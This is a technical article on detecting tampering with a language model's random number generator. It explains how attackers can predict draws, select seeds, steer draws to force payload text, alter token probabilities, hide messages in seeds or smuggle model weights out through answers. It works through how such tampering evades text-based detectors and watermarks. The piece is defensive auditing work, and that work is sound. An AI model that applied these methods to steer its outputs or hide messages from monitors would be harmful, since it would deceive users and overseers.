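# Detecting tampering with a language model's random number generator: checks outside the text

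## How a language model uses random numbers and what tampering changes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, uses these probabilities and a random number to pick one. That number normally comes from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. A draw is the random number, or set of numbers, that the sampler uses to pick one token.

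Whoever controls the random draw can push the text towards chosen tokens, predict the text or hide a mark in it. Inspecting the model's weights will not reveal the tampering, because the weights play no part in the draw.

### From logits to the draw

The model's raw output is a list of scores, the logits, one for each token. The sampler divides each logit z by a setting called the temperature, T, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

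p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and raising it to 2 flattens the distribution to 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263.

Most services then filter the list. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.75 and T = 1, the sampler keeps A and B (which together hold 0.8), removes C, and rescales the probabilities of A and B to 0.625 and 0.375.

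Recomputing an output requires applying these steps in their original order. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, applies repetition penalties first, then temperature, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying inference, gives an algorithm that filters before applying the temperature. At T = 2 and top-p 0.75, vLLM's order keeps C because A and B have a combined probability of only 0.737. Filtering first removes C, because the temperature has not yet flattened the distribution. An auditor who filtered first when checking vLLM's output would therefore mistake a correctly sampled C for a forbidden token.

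Some tokens are chosen without a random draw, so a corrupted PRNG does not affect that choice. When the temperature is zero (vLLM counts anything below 0.00001 as zero), the engine takes the most probable token. llama.cpp, an engine that runs models on ordinary computers, also skips the PRNG when top-p leaves a single candidate, as Mächtle, Sander and colleagues point out in *Steganography Without Modification* (2026).

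By default, vLLM computes the token probabilities it reports from the original logits, before applying penalties, temperature and filters. If someone alters the probabilities just before the draw, a customer who requests token probabilities along with the text still receives the model's original values, which don't show the change.

### Two ways of drawing a token

Inverse transform sampling lays the token probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1. Token A covers the interval from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, and C from 0.8 to 1. The PRNG supplies a number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the sampler returns the token whose interval contains u. If u is 0.62, the sampler returns B. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write the same rule as a running total: the sampler adds up the probabilities and stops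 at the first token where the total exceeds u. In this example, the total is 0.5 after A and 0.8 after B, so it first exceeds 0.62 at B.

The Gumbel-max method draws a separate random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, for every candidate token. It adds the noise −ln(−ln r), which follows the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Engines often instead divide each probability p by a random number q from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and pick the token with the largest quotient. For example, if tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their q values are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the quotients are 0.56, 1.00 and 0.29, so the engine picks B. The two forms are equivalent because ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q and −ln q follows the Gumbel distribution.

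This method also picks tokens with the right frequencies, though the reason is less obvious. The token with the largest p/q also has the smallest q/p, and q/p is an exponential waiting time with rate p. Among independent exponential waiting times, the chance that a given one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the tokens' probabilities, which sum to 1, so the method picks A half the time, B three times in ten and C twice in ten, as the inverse transform does.

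The inverse transform needs one random number per token, while the exponential form, as vLLM implements it, needs one for every entry in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, producing a single token therefore takes 100,000 random numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) generate these in parallel, and vLLM uses this method because PyTorch's standard sampling function forces the CPU and the GPU to wait for each other.

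The two methods give the same distribution, but they generally produce different tokens from the same seed. Anyone checking a particular output has to know which method produced it.

### The path of the random bits

The randomness used to choose a token can pass through four stages. It may start in an entropy source, a physical or operating-system process that supplies unpredictable values. The inference engine takes a seed from this source or elsewhere. A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) expands the seed into a sequence of numbers, and the sampler uses them to choose tokens.

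Different software handles each stage. The operating system and the processor supply entropy, which C++ programs usually obtain through a standard-library facility called std::random_device. The engine's code determines whether to use that facility. According to the source file *llama sampler*, llama.cpp uses it when the user sets no seed, but falls back on the system clock if the library indicates that std::random_device is not a true source of randomness. Either way, the seed has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values.

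vLLM does not ask. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, the engine's global seed defaults to 0, and an operator can change the value but cannot leave it unset, because separate worker processes have to sample the same tokens in techniques such as speculative decoding (where a small model drafts text for a larger one to confirm). The older V0 engine, by contrast, vLLM left unseeded by default. So the seed of a current vLLM server with default settings is a published constant. An outsider who wanted to predict the draws would still have to know how many random numbers earlier requests had used up, which depends on traffic, but the seed itself is no secret.

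PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM is built on, usually runs the PRNG. On NVIDIA GPUs, it uses the Philox4x32-10 algorithm, according to PyTorch's *Generator* documentation. Philox computes its output from a seed and a position in the stream, both 64-bit numbers in PyTorch, and anyone who has both can regenerate the draws. PyTorch also provides functions that read and overwrite a generator's state. Any library loaded into the same process can call them, which is one reason an inference server's randomness depends on more code than the sampler.

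Published accounts of the defaults differ slightly. Mächtle and colleagues report that llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library both default to the inverse transform with an older PRNG, the Mersenne Twister, while vLLM defaults to the exponential form with Philox. The claim about Transformers seems too broad, because the library runs on PyTorch and should therefore also use Philox on an NVIDIA GPU. The Mersenne Twister would be correct at most for runs on a CPU.

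The entry for vLLM is incomplete. In vLLM's current source code, an NVIDIA GPU uses the exponential form only when no top-k or top-p filter is active or when some request in the batch (the group of requests the GPU processes together) has its own seed. Otherwise, vLLM uses the FlashInfer library, which performs rejection sampling by drawing candidate tokens until one passes the filter. FlashInfer also takes a Philox seed and stream position. The vLLM developers describe its results as statistically equivalent to those of the exponential form but warn that the tokens may differ.

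| Where sampling runs | Sampler | PRNG | Seed if nobody sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, NVIDIA GPU, filter active, no seeded request in the batch | Rejection sampling in FlashInfer | Philox | 0 |
| vLLM, NVIDIA GPU, most other cases | Exponential form | Philox4x32-10 in PyTorch | 0 |
| vLLM, most CPUs | Gumbel-max | SplitMix64, which PyTorch seeds afresh at each step | 0 |
| llama.cpp | Inverse transform | Mersenne Twister | From std::random_device or the clock |

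A single seeded request moves its whole batch to the exponential form, so the sampler used for a customer's unseeded request can depend on which other requests are in the batch.

The code contains other unintentional oddities that an auditor could mistake for tampering. On one AMD chip architecture, vLLM generates a single vector of noise and shares it among all the requests in a batch when no filter is active and no request is seeded. Two customers who sent the same prompt at the same time could then receive the same randomly chosen token.

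These defaults are also about to become outdated. vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* describes a new execution core with its own Gumbel-max code, which its developers say is not yet feature-complete. The new core keeps no running state for its random numbers. In a February 2026 copy of the code, it computes the noise directly from the request's seed, the position in the text and the index of the token. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* announcement of March 2026 offered the new core as an option and planned to make it the default. An auditor therefore needs the engine's exact version and configuration, not just the framework's name.

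### The watermark's generator is a different one

Some services run a second PRNG alongside the sampler's to watermark their text so that they can recognise it later. In a green-list watermark, the software seeds this second generator with a combination of a secret key and the preceding tokens. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" part, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" part. The software adds a small bonus to the logits of the green tokens, and the sampler then draws as usual. A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Unwatermarked text of N tokens should contain about γN of them, and the z-score measures the excess in standard deviations: z = (green count − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 with a standard deviation of 7.1, so a count of 128 gives a z-score of about 4. The test is one-sided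 because only an excess of green tokens points to the watermark.

The watermark fails unless the key holder can reproduce the keyed generator's output exactly, whereas a service normally wants nobody outside to be able to reproduce the sampler's output. If someone replaces the keyed generator on the server, the lists used for writing no longer match the lists used for detection, and the z-score falls towards zero. Replacing the sampler's PRNG does not change the lists. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues), one of two attack papers from May 2026, uses a single symbol for both generators, which makes it hard to tell from the threat model which one the attacker controls, but the formulas show that the attack acts on the sampling side.

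### Four kinds of tampering

The table shows how each kind of tampering affects inverse transform sampling from the three-token distribution above (A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2). Honest sampling with u = 0.62 gives B.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Does the distribution of the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable generator | The draws look uniform, but someone else can reproduce them | The server draws 0.62 and writes B; an outsider computed 0.62 beforehand and expected B | No |
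| Selected seed | Someone runs an honest PRNG with a seed picked for the output it gives | Of two seeds, one gives 0.62 and the other 0.91; the operator uses the other, and C comes out | Depends on how they pick |
| Steered draw | Code reads the probabilities, then chooses the number to return | The code finds that C lies between 0.8 and 1 and returns 0.9 | Usually |
| Altered probabilities | Code in the randomness module changes the distribution before an honest draw | The code triples C's weight, and 0.62 now gives C | Yes |

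A predictable generator only makes the model's output easier to predict. If the model gives answer A a probability of one half, A still appears about half the time over many requests, and each answer is one the model could well have given. The predictability harms only people who relied on the output being unpredictable, such as someone who let the model pick a password or a lottery winner.

When an operator selects the seed, the effect depends on how many seeds they try. If they try two and keep one that yields C whenever either does, C appears with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 instead of 0.2. With ten seeds, the probability is 0.89. A seed can also carry a message, and then the distribution may not change at all. In the scheme Mächtle and colleagues studied, the sender puts up to 32 bits of encrypted message in the seed, the engine runs unmodified, and a receiver with the same model recovers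 the seed by testing all the candidates against the text. Encrypted bits look uniform, so the seeds look like ones an untampered machine might have used. In both cases the PRNG and the sampler work as designed, so inspecting their code will reveal no fault.

Steering is more powerful because the attacker can choose again at every token. A program that always steers toward C gets it every time, whereas an untampered sampler would produce it one time in five. This changes the distribution so much that a cautious attacker would steer only occasionally. Steering can also leave the distribution looking unchanged to anyone without a secret key, and You and colleagues cite watermarks with a cryptographic proof of this property.

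In the last row, the random number is untampered, but C's weight is tripled. This turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.357, 0.214 and 0.429. The stretch for C now begins at 0.571, so u = 0.62 lands in it. The paper by You and colleagues presents its attack as a replacement of the PRNG, but its central formula makes this same kind of change, multiplying the probabilities of chosen target tokens by a boost factor and rescaling. A defender who checked only that the PRNG's output is uniform would therefore miss it.

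### Who might tamper and who wants to know

You and colleagues consider a compromised dependency, in which an attacker uses a package repository or an update to slip altered code into a library that the inference server loads. The operator is then a victim and has good reason to look for tampering. It can read source code, compare what it installed with what the developers published, and monitor its own machines. The attacker can carry out any of the four kinds of tampering if the library runs where it can access the generator or the probabilities.

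An insider or an intruder on the server is harder to deal with because they may be able to switch off the operator's checks. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the inference server is compromised. They worry mainly that an attacker will steal the model's weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers, though they also mention manipulated outputs. They propose that a separate, better-protected server re-examine the traffic. An insider with access to the configuration can also select seeds without changing any code.

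The operator may be the one tampering. Karvonen and colleagues frame the problem this way: a provider claims to have followed a specification, including the model, the sampling settings and the seed, and a verifier doubts the claim. A customer with such doubts usually sees the text and perhaps some probabilities that the provider chose to report. Reading vLLM's public source code helps little, because the customer can't confirm that the provider runs that code. An auditor may have a contractual or legal right to see more, such as logs and machines, but the operator chooses what its own logs record, so the auditor needs evidence that the operator could not easily forge.

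Accidental faults are another reason to check. Karvonen and colleagues recall a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. Some English prompts got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The bug went undetected for weeks, even though it was crude, it was in Anthropic's own service, and no one was trying to hide it.

Tampering is probably hardest to detect when a dishonest operator selects a seed for the output it produces. The code has not been altered, the machine has loaded the right software, and rerunning the request with the recorded seed reproduces the answer exactly. To catch this, the auditor would have to establish how the operator obtained the seed and whether the operator committed to it before seeing its output.

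## What tests on the text can and cannot show

A content-side test uses only the generated text and, in some cases, the model's probabilities for it. Papers on sampling call tampering "undetectable" by such tests in two different senses. An auditor who confuses the two senses will either trust the tests too much or give up on them too early.

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* uses "undetectable" in the weaker sense. The defender runs a fixed set of m detectors, each with its own threshold, and the attack counts as undetectable if no reading exceeds its threshold. The result holds only for those detectors at those thresholds, so another detector could still detect the attack.

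In the stronger sense, which comes from cryptography, no efficient test exists. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, defines this sense by letting a tester send any prompts, choosing each one after reading the earlier answers, and requiring that no feasible computation can tell the altered model from the original. So no efficiently computable measure of text quality can change, because such a measure would itself be a test. The survey defines only this computational version because a tester with unlimited computing power could try every possible key, which makes the absolute version impossible to achieve.

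No experiment can establish the stronger claim. For a predictable generator, though, there is a short proof.

### A proof for the predictable generator

Suppose someone knows the seed of a server's PRNG and can reproduce every draw, while the PRNG and the sampler otherwise work normally. Suppose also that an auditor has a test, T, that can tell this server's text from the text of a server with truly random draws. The auditor could then turn T into a test on numbers:

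1. Take a long list of numbers that came either from the PRNG or from a truly random source.
2. Run the model and the sampler with these numbers as the draws, and answer every prompt that T requires.
3. Report T's verdict.

T receives text from the truly random server if the numbers are truly random, and from the predictable server if they came from the PRNG. The new test therefore succeeds exactly as often as T does. If T flags 60% of the predictable server's texts and 50% of the truly random server's, the new test flags 60% of the PRNG's lists and 50% of the random ones. But a PRNG is cryptographically secure only if no efficient test has a noticeable gap between these two rates, so T cannot exist if the PRNG is secure.

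*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses this argument for inverse transform sampling. The argument also applies to the Gumbel-max method, since step 2 can run any sampler. Giving the auditor the model's weights and every token probability doesn't help, because step 2 already runs the whole model.

In practice the auditor compares the suspect server with an honest one that also runs a PRNG. If both PRNGs are secure and both seeds are secret, neither server's text differs noticeably from text sampled with true randomness, so the two servers' texts don't differ noticeably from each other.

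A tamperer can also mark the text without failing any efficient test. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, replace the model's random bits with codewords that look random to anyone without a decoding key. Their basic scheme treats tokens as bits. If the model gives a 1 the probability 0.3, a codeword bit of 0 always produces a 0, and a codeword bit of 1 produces a 1 with probability 0.6. Both codeword bits are equally common, so a 1 still appears 30% of the time, but the token is correlated with the codeword bit. The key holder can therefore treat the text as a noisy copy of the codeword and decode it, even after random changes to any fixed share of the tokens below one half. Christ and Gunn note that the simplest of these codes are also backdoored PRNGs. Their proof that the codewords look random relies on common cryptographic assumptions about how hard it is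 to solve noisy linear equations.

### What the proof requires

The proof requires a secure PRNG, and the ones in common use for AI are not secure. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks on Philox and a related generator, Threefry, that need little computation. The proof therefore does not strictly cover vLLM on an NVIDIA GPU, which uses Philox. These attacks don't by themselves give an auditor a working test on text, because they may need the exact random numbers, and a token reveals only the range in which a draw fell.

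The seed must also be secret and long enough that nobody can try every value. vLLM's default seed of 0 fails the first requirement, and llama.cpp's 32-bit seeds fail the second.

To stay hidden in the text, tampering needs fresh random draws for each answer. Christ and Gunn discuss a watermark that reuses one seed for every answer. Any single answer has the right distribution, but the first token has the same bias every time. Picking at random from a stored family of seeds reduces the repetition, but an efficient tester without the key can still detect the watermark. For example, the tester can send the same prompt repeatedly until a long answer repeats word for word. With 10,000 seeds, the chance of a duplicate reaches one half after about 118 requests. With 32-bit seeds, it takes about 77,000, and a duplicate from a llama.cpp server would not be evidence of tampering, because an untampered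 server also uses 32-bit seeds. Rounding differences between runs can also hide a duplicate.

Finally, the proof requires the sampler to use the draws unchanged. When code steers a draw, the number depends on the probabilities, so step 2 has no independent list of numbers to use. The proof doesn't cover altered probabilities either. Some steering is still undetectable, as Christ and Gunn's scheme shows, but the tamperer has to construct it carefully. Ordinary steering changes how often tokens appear, which an auditor can measure.

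The auditor needs more text to detect a smaller change. Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token are those from the previous section (A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2), and an auditor sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers that begin with C. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed for the expected excess of C to reach five standard errors.

| Tampering | Frequency of C | Answers needed |
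|---|---|---|
| None, or a predictable generator | 0.200 | No number is enough |
| Altered probabilities, C's weight tripled | 0.429 | 77 |
| Selected seed, best of two for C | 0.360 | 156 |
| Draw steered to C one time in 10 | 0.280 | 625 |
| Draw steered to C one time in 100 | 0.208 | 62,500 |

If a tamperer steers the output a tenth as often, the auditor needs a hundred times as much text to detect it. A tamperer can therefore steer rarely enough to avoid detection, however much text the auditor decides to test, but only by giving up most of the influence.

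### No alarm from six detectors

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You et al.) tested three watermarks: the green-list scheme, Unigram (which keeps one green list for all positions) and DipMark (which aims to preserve the model's distribution). The tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and generated 2,000 tokens for each of three finance prompts. The attack boosts a set of target words. In the "aware" version, the attacker knows the watermark key and boosts only the target words on the green list. In the "blind" version, the attacker boosts all of them.

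In the main result, the aware attack increased the green-list watermark's z-score on Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 22.99 to 55.61, and none of six detectors raised an alarm. The detectors measured token ranks, divergence from the unattacked token distribution, perplexity, entropy, repetition and log-likelihood. According to the paper, its claim covers only tests on the text, and code signing, reproducible builds and attestation could still expose the attack.

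Even with that restriction, parts of the paper claim too much. Its abstract describes the bias as statistically independent of all content-side detector statistics, a claim in the stronger sense. But the paper counts an attack as successful only if the target words become more frequent, and anyone can measure word frequency from the text.

The attack raised the share of target words from 0.221 of the tokens to 0.615. If tokens were independent, the standard error of the lower rate over 2,000 tokens would be √(0.221 × 0.779 / 2,000), or 0.0093, and the increase would be about 42 standard errors. Words on one subject appear in clusters, so the true figure is smaller. But even if 2,000 tokens carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the increase would still be 9.5 standard errors.

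This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the target words and their natural rate. An auditor who has the model doesn't need the natural rate. A word's expected count is the sum of the probabilities p that the model gave it at each position, and the variance is the sum of p(1 − p). The tokens don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the preceding text into account. An auditor who doesn't know the target words would have to test the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a single token would need an excess of about five standard errors to count as evidence, and an attacker who spread the boost over many words could keep each one below that. If the service uses a watermark, the auditor also needs its key, because the watermark changes the probabilities too.

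The six detectors had generous thresholds. The token-rank detector measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and raises an alarm above 0.15. For two samples of 2,000 independent tokens each, the textbook threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.062. The attacked texts scored 0.072 (aware) and 0.077 (blind), so the textbook threshold would have flagged both. Dependence between tokens justifies a looser threshold, but it should be set by comparing many unattacked texts with each other. The paper also reports that no reading exceeded 56% of its threshold, but repetition, at 0.254 against a threshold of 0.30, reached 85%.

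Whoever holds the watermark key can also check the watermark score for signs of tampering. You et al. state that the green list held half the vocabulary, but then the z-score of a 2,000-token text could not exceed 44.7 even if every token were green. Their reported green share of 0.789 does give a z-score of about 55.7 if the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, so they probably used a quarter. If so, the attack raised the share of green tokens from about 0.47 to 0.79. The one-sided watermark test would pass such a text, but an operator who keeps a chart of typical scores would notice that the score had more than doubled.

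The paper's figures conflict in other places too. "Survival" is the attacked z-score divided by the unattacked one. For what the paper describes as identical settings, the text and the table of detector results disagree:

| Version of the attack | Survival in the text | Survival in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 1.169 | 2.419 |
| Blind | 0.125 | 1.143 |

The disagreement over the blind attack matters most. A survival of 0.125 would mean that the z-score fell from about 22 to about 3, so the attack would have nearly erased the watermark it supposedly preserves. You et al. attribute the deviation to finite-sample variance, but a z-score normally varies by only about 1.

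It is also unclear which strength of attack produced which result. The paper reports both the zero alarms and the target rate of 0.615 for its milder settings, a tenfold boost at about 30% of positions. By the paper's own formula, those settings should raise the target rate from its natural 0.221 to at most 0.38, unless the boosted words made further target words more likely. The stronger settings, a fiftyfold boost at 70% of positions, could raise it to as much as 0.72. The zero alarms may therefore have come from a mild attack and the high target rate from a stronger one. With draws from a quantum generator, the paper's proposed defence, the target rate was 0.370, close to what the mild boost alone would produce.

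The experiment is a good reason not to rely on these six detectors, but it doesn't show that an attacker can nearly triple the frequency of chosen words without leaving evidence in the text.

### Forced text and its surprisal

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the earlier of the two attack papers, describes steering every draw to make a model write a chosen text, the payload. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote the whole payload in 538 of 540 trials across nine combinations of temperature and top-p. On four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all 720 trials succeeded. Safety training made no difference, because it changes the model's probabilities but not the sampler.

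The paper attributes both failures to target tokens with a probability below 10⁻⁷, whose interval is too narrow for the computer's number format. It also says the trials targeted only tokens with a non-negligible probability, so the success rate doesn't apply to arbitrary text. A steered draw cannot produce a token that top-k or top-p has removed, because that token has no interval left. If an auditor finds a token that the filters should have excluded, the cause is something other than a steered draw, such as altered probabilities or a bug.

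Forcing a token leaves a trace that depends on the token's probability. The surprisal of a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.5 has 1 bit and one with probability 0.01 has 6.6. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) calls the sum of −log p over a text's tokens its empirical entropy. Under honest sampling, the average surprisal at each position equals the entropy of the model's distribution there. A likelihood test adds up the differences between each token's surprisal and the entropy at its position, and flags the text when the total is too large.

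In the three-token example, the tokens have surprisals of 1, 1.74 and 2.32 bits. The entropy is 1.49 bits and the standard deviation is 0.53 bits. Forcing C every time makes the surprisal exceed the entropy by 0.84 bits per token. After ten tokens the total excess is 8.4 bits, which is five times the standard deviation of 1.7 bits for ten tokens.

The test works best on a block of unlikely text. Suppose honest text averages 2 bits per token with a standard deviation of 2 bits, and an attacker forces 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.01. The block has an excess of 93 bits, while the standard deviation for 20 honest tokens is about 9 bits. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about 63 bits, so a test on the whole answer would miss the block. An auditor should therefore move a short window along the text and raise the threshold to allow for the number of windows.

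You et al. assert that the earlier attack evades perplexity monitoring, which is a likelihood test because perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. They argue that the attack leaves the model's distribution unchanged. That is true, but a monitor computes perplexity from the tokens the sampler chose, and the attack changes those. The paper reports injection rates, latency, memory use and the uniformity of the quantum numbers, but no perplexity readings. The same group did measure perplexity in *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, but for an attack that makes likely words more frequent and does not force a fixed text.

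Some forced tokens are too probable for the likelihood test to detect. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, a forced "no" has a surprisal of only 1.3 bits, and honest sampling would produce it two times in five. Yet changing that single decision can matter more to the customer than inserting a long advertisement.

An attacker can also change how often each token appears while keeping the average surprisal the same. In the three-token example, if the attacker writes A 63% of the time, C 37% of the time and never writes B, the average stays at 1.49 bits, although C appears nearly twice as often as it should. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness on Llama 3.1 8B. They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, then adjusted its temperature until the average surprisal matched that of the original. A detector based on the average then performed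 almost at chance level.

The average works fairly well for faults that nobody is trying to hide. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B model, it detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random in 1% of cases. The basic form of Karvonen and colleagues' test, which uses the seed, missed both when they pooled reference data from different GPUs. For problems such as compressed weights, however, the average needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples. The auditor must also apply the service's temperature and filters before computing the probabilities.

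### Comparing the service with a reference model

Two further tests compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe both.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, and scores each answer by how highly the trusted model ranks its tokens. If both sources sample from the same distribution, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference scores, so its positions over many prompts should be uniformly distributed. Too many positions near one end suggest that the service picks less likely or more likely tokens than it should. The auditor needs the trusted model's probabilities but neither the seed nor the service's cooperation.

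Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) use a two-sample test, which needs no probabilities at all. The auditor collects one set of answers from the service and another from the trusted copy, and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their characters or tokens agree. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = average similarity within the service's set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

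If the two sources match, the value should be close to zero. The auditor can find the threshold by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the value.

Both tests can catch altered probabilities, frequent steering, and selected seeds if the selection consistently favours the same kind of answer. The proof above shows that they are useless against a predictable generator with a long secret seed. They also miss small changes. Zhu and colleagues report that their test could not reliably tell a model with 8-bit weights from the original, and steering one draw in 100 could easily have a smaller effect than the change to 8-bit weights.

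The trusted copy has to be independent of the service. If both load the same compromised library, both produce the same altered distribution and the tests pass. A customer's tests can also miss tampering if a dishonest operator recognises the repeated test prompts, answers them honestly and tampers with the rest.

Comparing distributions cannot settle a dispute over one answer. If an operator tries two seeds for a single lottery draw and keeps the one that favours a friend, the winner is still someone the model could have picked, and there is no second draw to compare it with.

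### Recovering the seed from the text

When the seed is short, an auditor can learn much more from a single answer. Mächtle and colleagues built a search that reads messages hidden in llama.cpp's seeds by trying all 2³² seeds against the text, and an auditor can use the same search.

With a known prompt, the search runs the same model over the text and works out the interval that the draw for each token must have fallen in. It then discards every seed that produces a draw outside its interval. For a token of probability p, a wrong seed's draw falls in the interval with probability p. The expected number of wrong seeds left is therefore 2³² multiplied by all the token probabilities, or 2^(32 − S), where S is the total surprisal of the text in bits. Once S reaches 42 bits, the chance that any wrong seed remains is below 1 in 1,000. At 1.49 bits per token, the text reaches 42 bits in 29 tokens.

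Real text contains many tokens that the model was nearly certain to choose, and these rule out almost no candidate seeds. Mächtle and colleagues generated 750 answers of up to 500 tokens with six models and recovered the seed in 84.5% of cases. A successful search took 34 seconds on average on one NVIDIA H200 GPU.

| Kind of text | Seeds recovered |
|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% |
| News in German | 96.0% |
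| Stories | 92.7% |
| Medical answers | 80.0% |
| Program code | 56.7% |

Code is the hardest case because brackets, keywords and indentation leave few plausible next tokens. About 24% of the tokens in code were practically certain, against 5% in English news. A text also doesn't show where one token ended and the next began, so "Hello" may be a single token or "Hell" followed by "o". The search has to follow each possibility, and 44 of the 116 failures hit a 100-second time limit. An auditor who obtains the token numbers from the server avoids this problem.

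The method also works without the prompt, though it needs more text. Mächtle and colleagues substituted an empty prompt, which gives only approximate intervals, and chose the seed with the most matches. At a temperature of 1.1 with top-p switched off, seed recovery reached 100% by 600 to 800 tokens for most combinations of model and subject, and the search took about 12 seconds. In a smaller search over a million seeds, the recovery rate was zero at a temperature of 0.1 and up to 74% at 1.1.

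The proof for predictable generators fails for a server with 32-bit seeds and a known PRNG, because this search is an efficient test that distinguishes the server's text from truly random sampling in about half a minute. Any outsider with the model can run this search, so the server's draws are not secret even if nobody has tampered with the server. How much of the remaining output the outsider can predict depends on how often the engine changes its seed.

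A recovered seed is strong evidence that an unmodified sampler produced the answer. If someone had steered even one draw, or altered the probabilities enough to change one token, the text would normally fit no seed, so the search is far more sensitive than counting words. A failed search is much weaker evidence of tampering, since the search also failed on 15.5% of the honest answers. After a failure, the auditor could look for a seed that matches nearly every token. If the tampered code still advances the original PRNG at each step, the mismatches would show which tokens someone had changed.

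Comparing the seeds from many answers can point to a faulty or manipulated source, for example if the seed is constant, repeats often or follows the clock. This check would not detect seeds that carry encrypted messages, or a seed that an operator selected for a single answer.

The search also depends on knowing the PRNG. If an attacker has installed a private generator with a long key, no ordinary seed will fit the text, and the auditor cannot try every possible key. Failing to find a seed would still show that the service did not run the sampler it claims to use, if the auditor has ruled out ordinary causes such as a different model version.

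Mächtle and colleagues confirmed that the method extends to the exponential form used by vLLM, but left 64-bit seeds to future work. At the speed of their 12-second search, trying 2⁶⁴ seeds on one GPU would take about 1,600 years. A vLLM server that still has its default seed of 0 could be easier to check, since the auditor would only have to find the position in the random stream. Long, secret seeds and a secure PRNG stop outsiders from predicting the draws, but they also make this search impossible for any auditor who has no record of the seeds.

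## Auditing the source of randomness

If a server's seeds are long and secret, its text gives an auditor no way to find out where the random numbers came from. The auditor has to go to the machine and follow the numbers from their origin to the sampler. The audit has four steps:

1. List every source of random numbers that could influence a token.
2. Test the raw noise of each physical source.
3. Check how software turns the noise into seeds, and how often the PRNG receives a new one.
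4. Confirm that the sampler really uses the source.

The last step matters most on an inference server, because a faultless entropy source protects nothing if the sampler never reads it.

### Listing the sources

The list has to come from the running code and its configuration, because published descriptions can be wrong. For example, *Seed Hijacking* (You et al.) states that PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM all use the Mersenne Twister by default, but PyTorch's documentation gives Philox for NVIDIA GPUs. An auditor who relied on the paper would examine the wrong algorithm. The Mersenne Twister has a 19,968-bit state, so 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs reveal it completely and let anyone compute all later outputs, but this result does not apply to Philox.

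| Source | What the auditor records | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, processor or hardware device | Which facility supplies the bits, and what happens when it fails | Weak or repeated values after a restart |
| The engine's own seed | Where it comes from and how long it is | A constant, a short seed or a clock reading |
| Seeds in requests | Who may set them | Someone picks a seed for its output |
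| The PRNG on the CPU or GPU | The algorithm, and which code can overwrite its state | Another library resets it |
| Stored random numbers | Who can read and write the file or buffer | Someone copies or replaces them |

The list should include fallback sources, which are used only when another source fails. llama.cpp, for example, can switch to the system clock, and the server's text still looks ordinary after the switch. An auditor can look for fallbacks by disabling the entropy source on a spare server and restarting the engine, since a running PRNG can continue from its old seed. If the engine still starts and samples, it has another source, which belongs on the list.

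### The NIST standards

The usual reference for such an audit is the SP 800-90 series from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Part A specifies PRNGs, which NIST calls deterministic random bit generators (DRBGs). Part B covers entropy sources, and Part C describes how to combine the two.

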